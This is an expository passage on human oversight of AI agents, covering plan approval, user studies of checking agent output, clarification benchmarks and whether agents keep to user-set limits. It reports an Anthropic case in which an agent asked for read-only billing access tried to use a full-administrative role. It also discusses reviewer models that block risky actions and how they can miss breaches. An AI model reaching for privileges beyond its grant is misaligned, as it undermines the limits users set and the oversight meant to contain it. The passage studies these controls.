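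Magentic-UI proposes a plan as a list of steps, which the user edits or accepts. The agent then carries it out, asking for help if it gets stuck. Its developers tested this on 162 general research tasks, with a second language model in the user's place. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task, although it asked for help in only 10%.

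The gain is about 35 tasks, but in 18% of tasks, or about 29, the agent produced no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the simulated user solving tasks itself. The result shows that information from a user can help, but it gives little evidence about preferences, because every task had one correct answer. The agent and the simulated user both ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the completion rates are out of date.

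Twelve people then used the interface for an hour each. Seven edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Six saw no need to approve additions to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third choice besides yes and no at approval prompts. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, similarly recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

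Checking the finished work was harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report on the same sessions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart contained two.

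The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 more people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, but the added confidence is worrying because users who are confident in a wrong answer have little reason to check it again. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

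*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a larger experiment, had similar results. In it, 248 people worked with agents on six everyday tasks of differing risk, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents did well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people easily put too much trust in plans that merely seemed plausible. Showing three plans instead of one might help by letting users compare them, as it did for the delivery robot, but all three could share the same false assumption.

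### Whether the agent asks when a request is unclear

An approval prompt appears when the software classifies an action as risky, whereas a clarifying question depends on the model detecting that the user's intent is unclear. "Clean up the database" could mean deleting old records, removing duplicates or tidying column names, and an agent that picks one without asking may do harmless, competent work that the user didn't want.

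Researchers test whether agents ask before acting by removing information from a complete instruction. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents long tasks with missing details and a tool for asking a simulated user, who knows the original wording. It measures how often agents ask, how many questions they ask, and how much the success rate improves per question. If questions raise the success rate from 40% to 60%, the gain per question is ten percentage points for an agent that asks two per task and four points for one that asks five. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), LHAW contains 285 such tasks, and models differ widely in how they seek clarification. A second benchmark, HiL-Bench, penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask.

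Both penalties are needed, one for asking needless questions and one for failing to ask about unclear requests. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are unclear. An agent that always asks will catch all 30 but also ask 70 needless questions, while an agent that never asks will avoid those 70 questions but miss all 30 unclear requests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to ask when necessary either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

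Li and colleagues instead train the model with a reward for useful questions. A separate model, which stays unchanged during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

reward = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer without it).

If the reply to "Should I keep the test flights?" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply to "Shall I be careful?" leaves it at 0.3, the reward is zero. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The method needs a known correct answer for every training example, so it works better for questions about missing facts than for questions about preferences.

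An agent can ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 coding tasks with incomplete instructions and estimated how much each kind of missing information affected the result. Surplus questions wasted the user's effort, and irrelevant material in the answers offset what the agent learned. All these benchmarks use simulated users or fixed answers, so they don't show when a real person would stop replying.

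### Whether the agent keeps to the setting

A setting is useful only to the extent that the system follows it. If the drone's 5% limit is part of the planner's code, the planner can never select route A, but a language model given the limit as a written instruction could still select route A if it fails to apply the limit.

Claude Code lets users set limits either in the conversation or as stored rules. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload changes, the reviewing model will block matching actions. The model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction may be lost when a long conversation is condensed to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule, which the software stores separately and applies in every mode.

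Occasional lapses add up over a long task. An agent that keeps to its instructions in 98% of actions has a 64% chance of at least one breach in 50 actions (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer agent stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went further than it should, for example by deleting data irreversibly. If it caught the same share of these breaches, independently of one another, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 9%. The real chance could be higher, because two language models may misread an instruction in the same way. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer does not guarantee security and examines only requests to leave the sandbox.

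An agent can overreach even when no one intends harm. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing information and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The request was already clear, so better sliders or clearer options would not have prevented the attempt.

To test whether a model follows a stated risk preference, testers need to vary the wording and the preference separately. For the drone, they could give the model the five routes and ask for the best survival with a crash probability of at most 5%. The model should choose B, and should still choose B when they write the limit as "one in 20", shuffle the rows and repeat the request many times. It should choose C when they change the limit to 1%, and A when they change it to 8%. A model that chose B every time would be consistent but would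 be ignoring the limit. ParetoChat's two readings of "minimize" show how easily a system can fail when only the wording changes.

The problem is harder in medical triage. The In the Moment programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, concerns matching triage decisions to the attributes of a chosen decision-maker. Willingness to take risks with a patient has no agreed unit, so testers can't calculate the right answer as they can for a 5% limit. They have to give the software and the person it is meant to match cases that are new to both, then compare their choices.

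For an agent that works for hours, the test also has to last long enough for the software to condense the conversation, because a limit that holds for the first ten actions may no longer hold by the two-hundredth.
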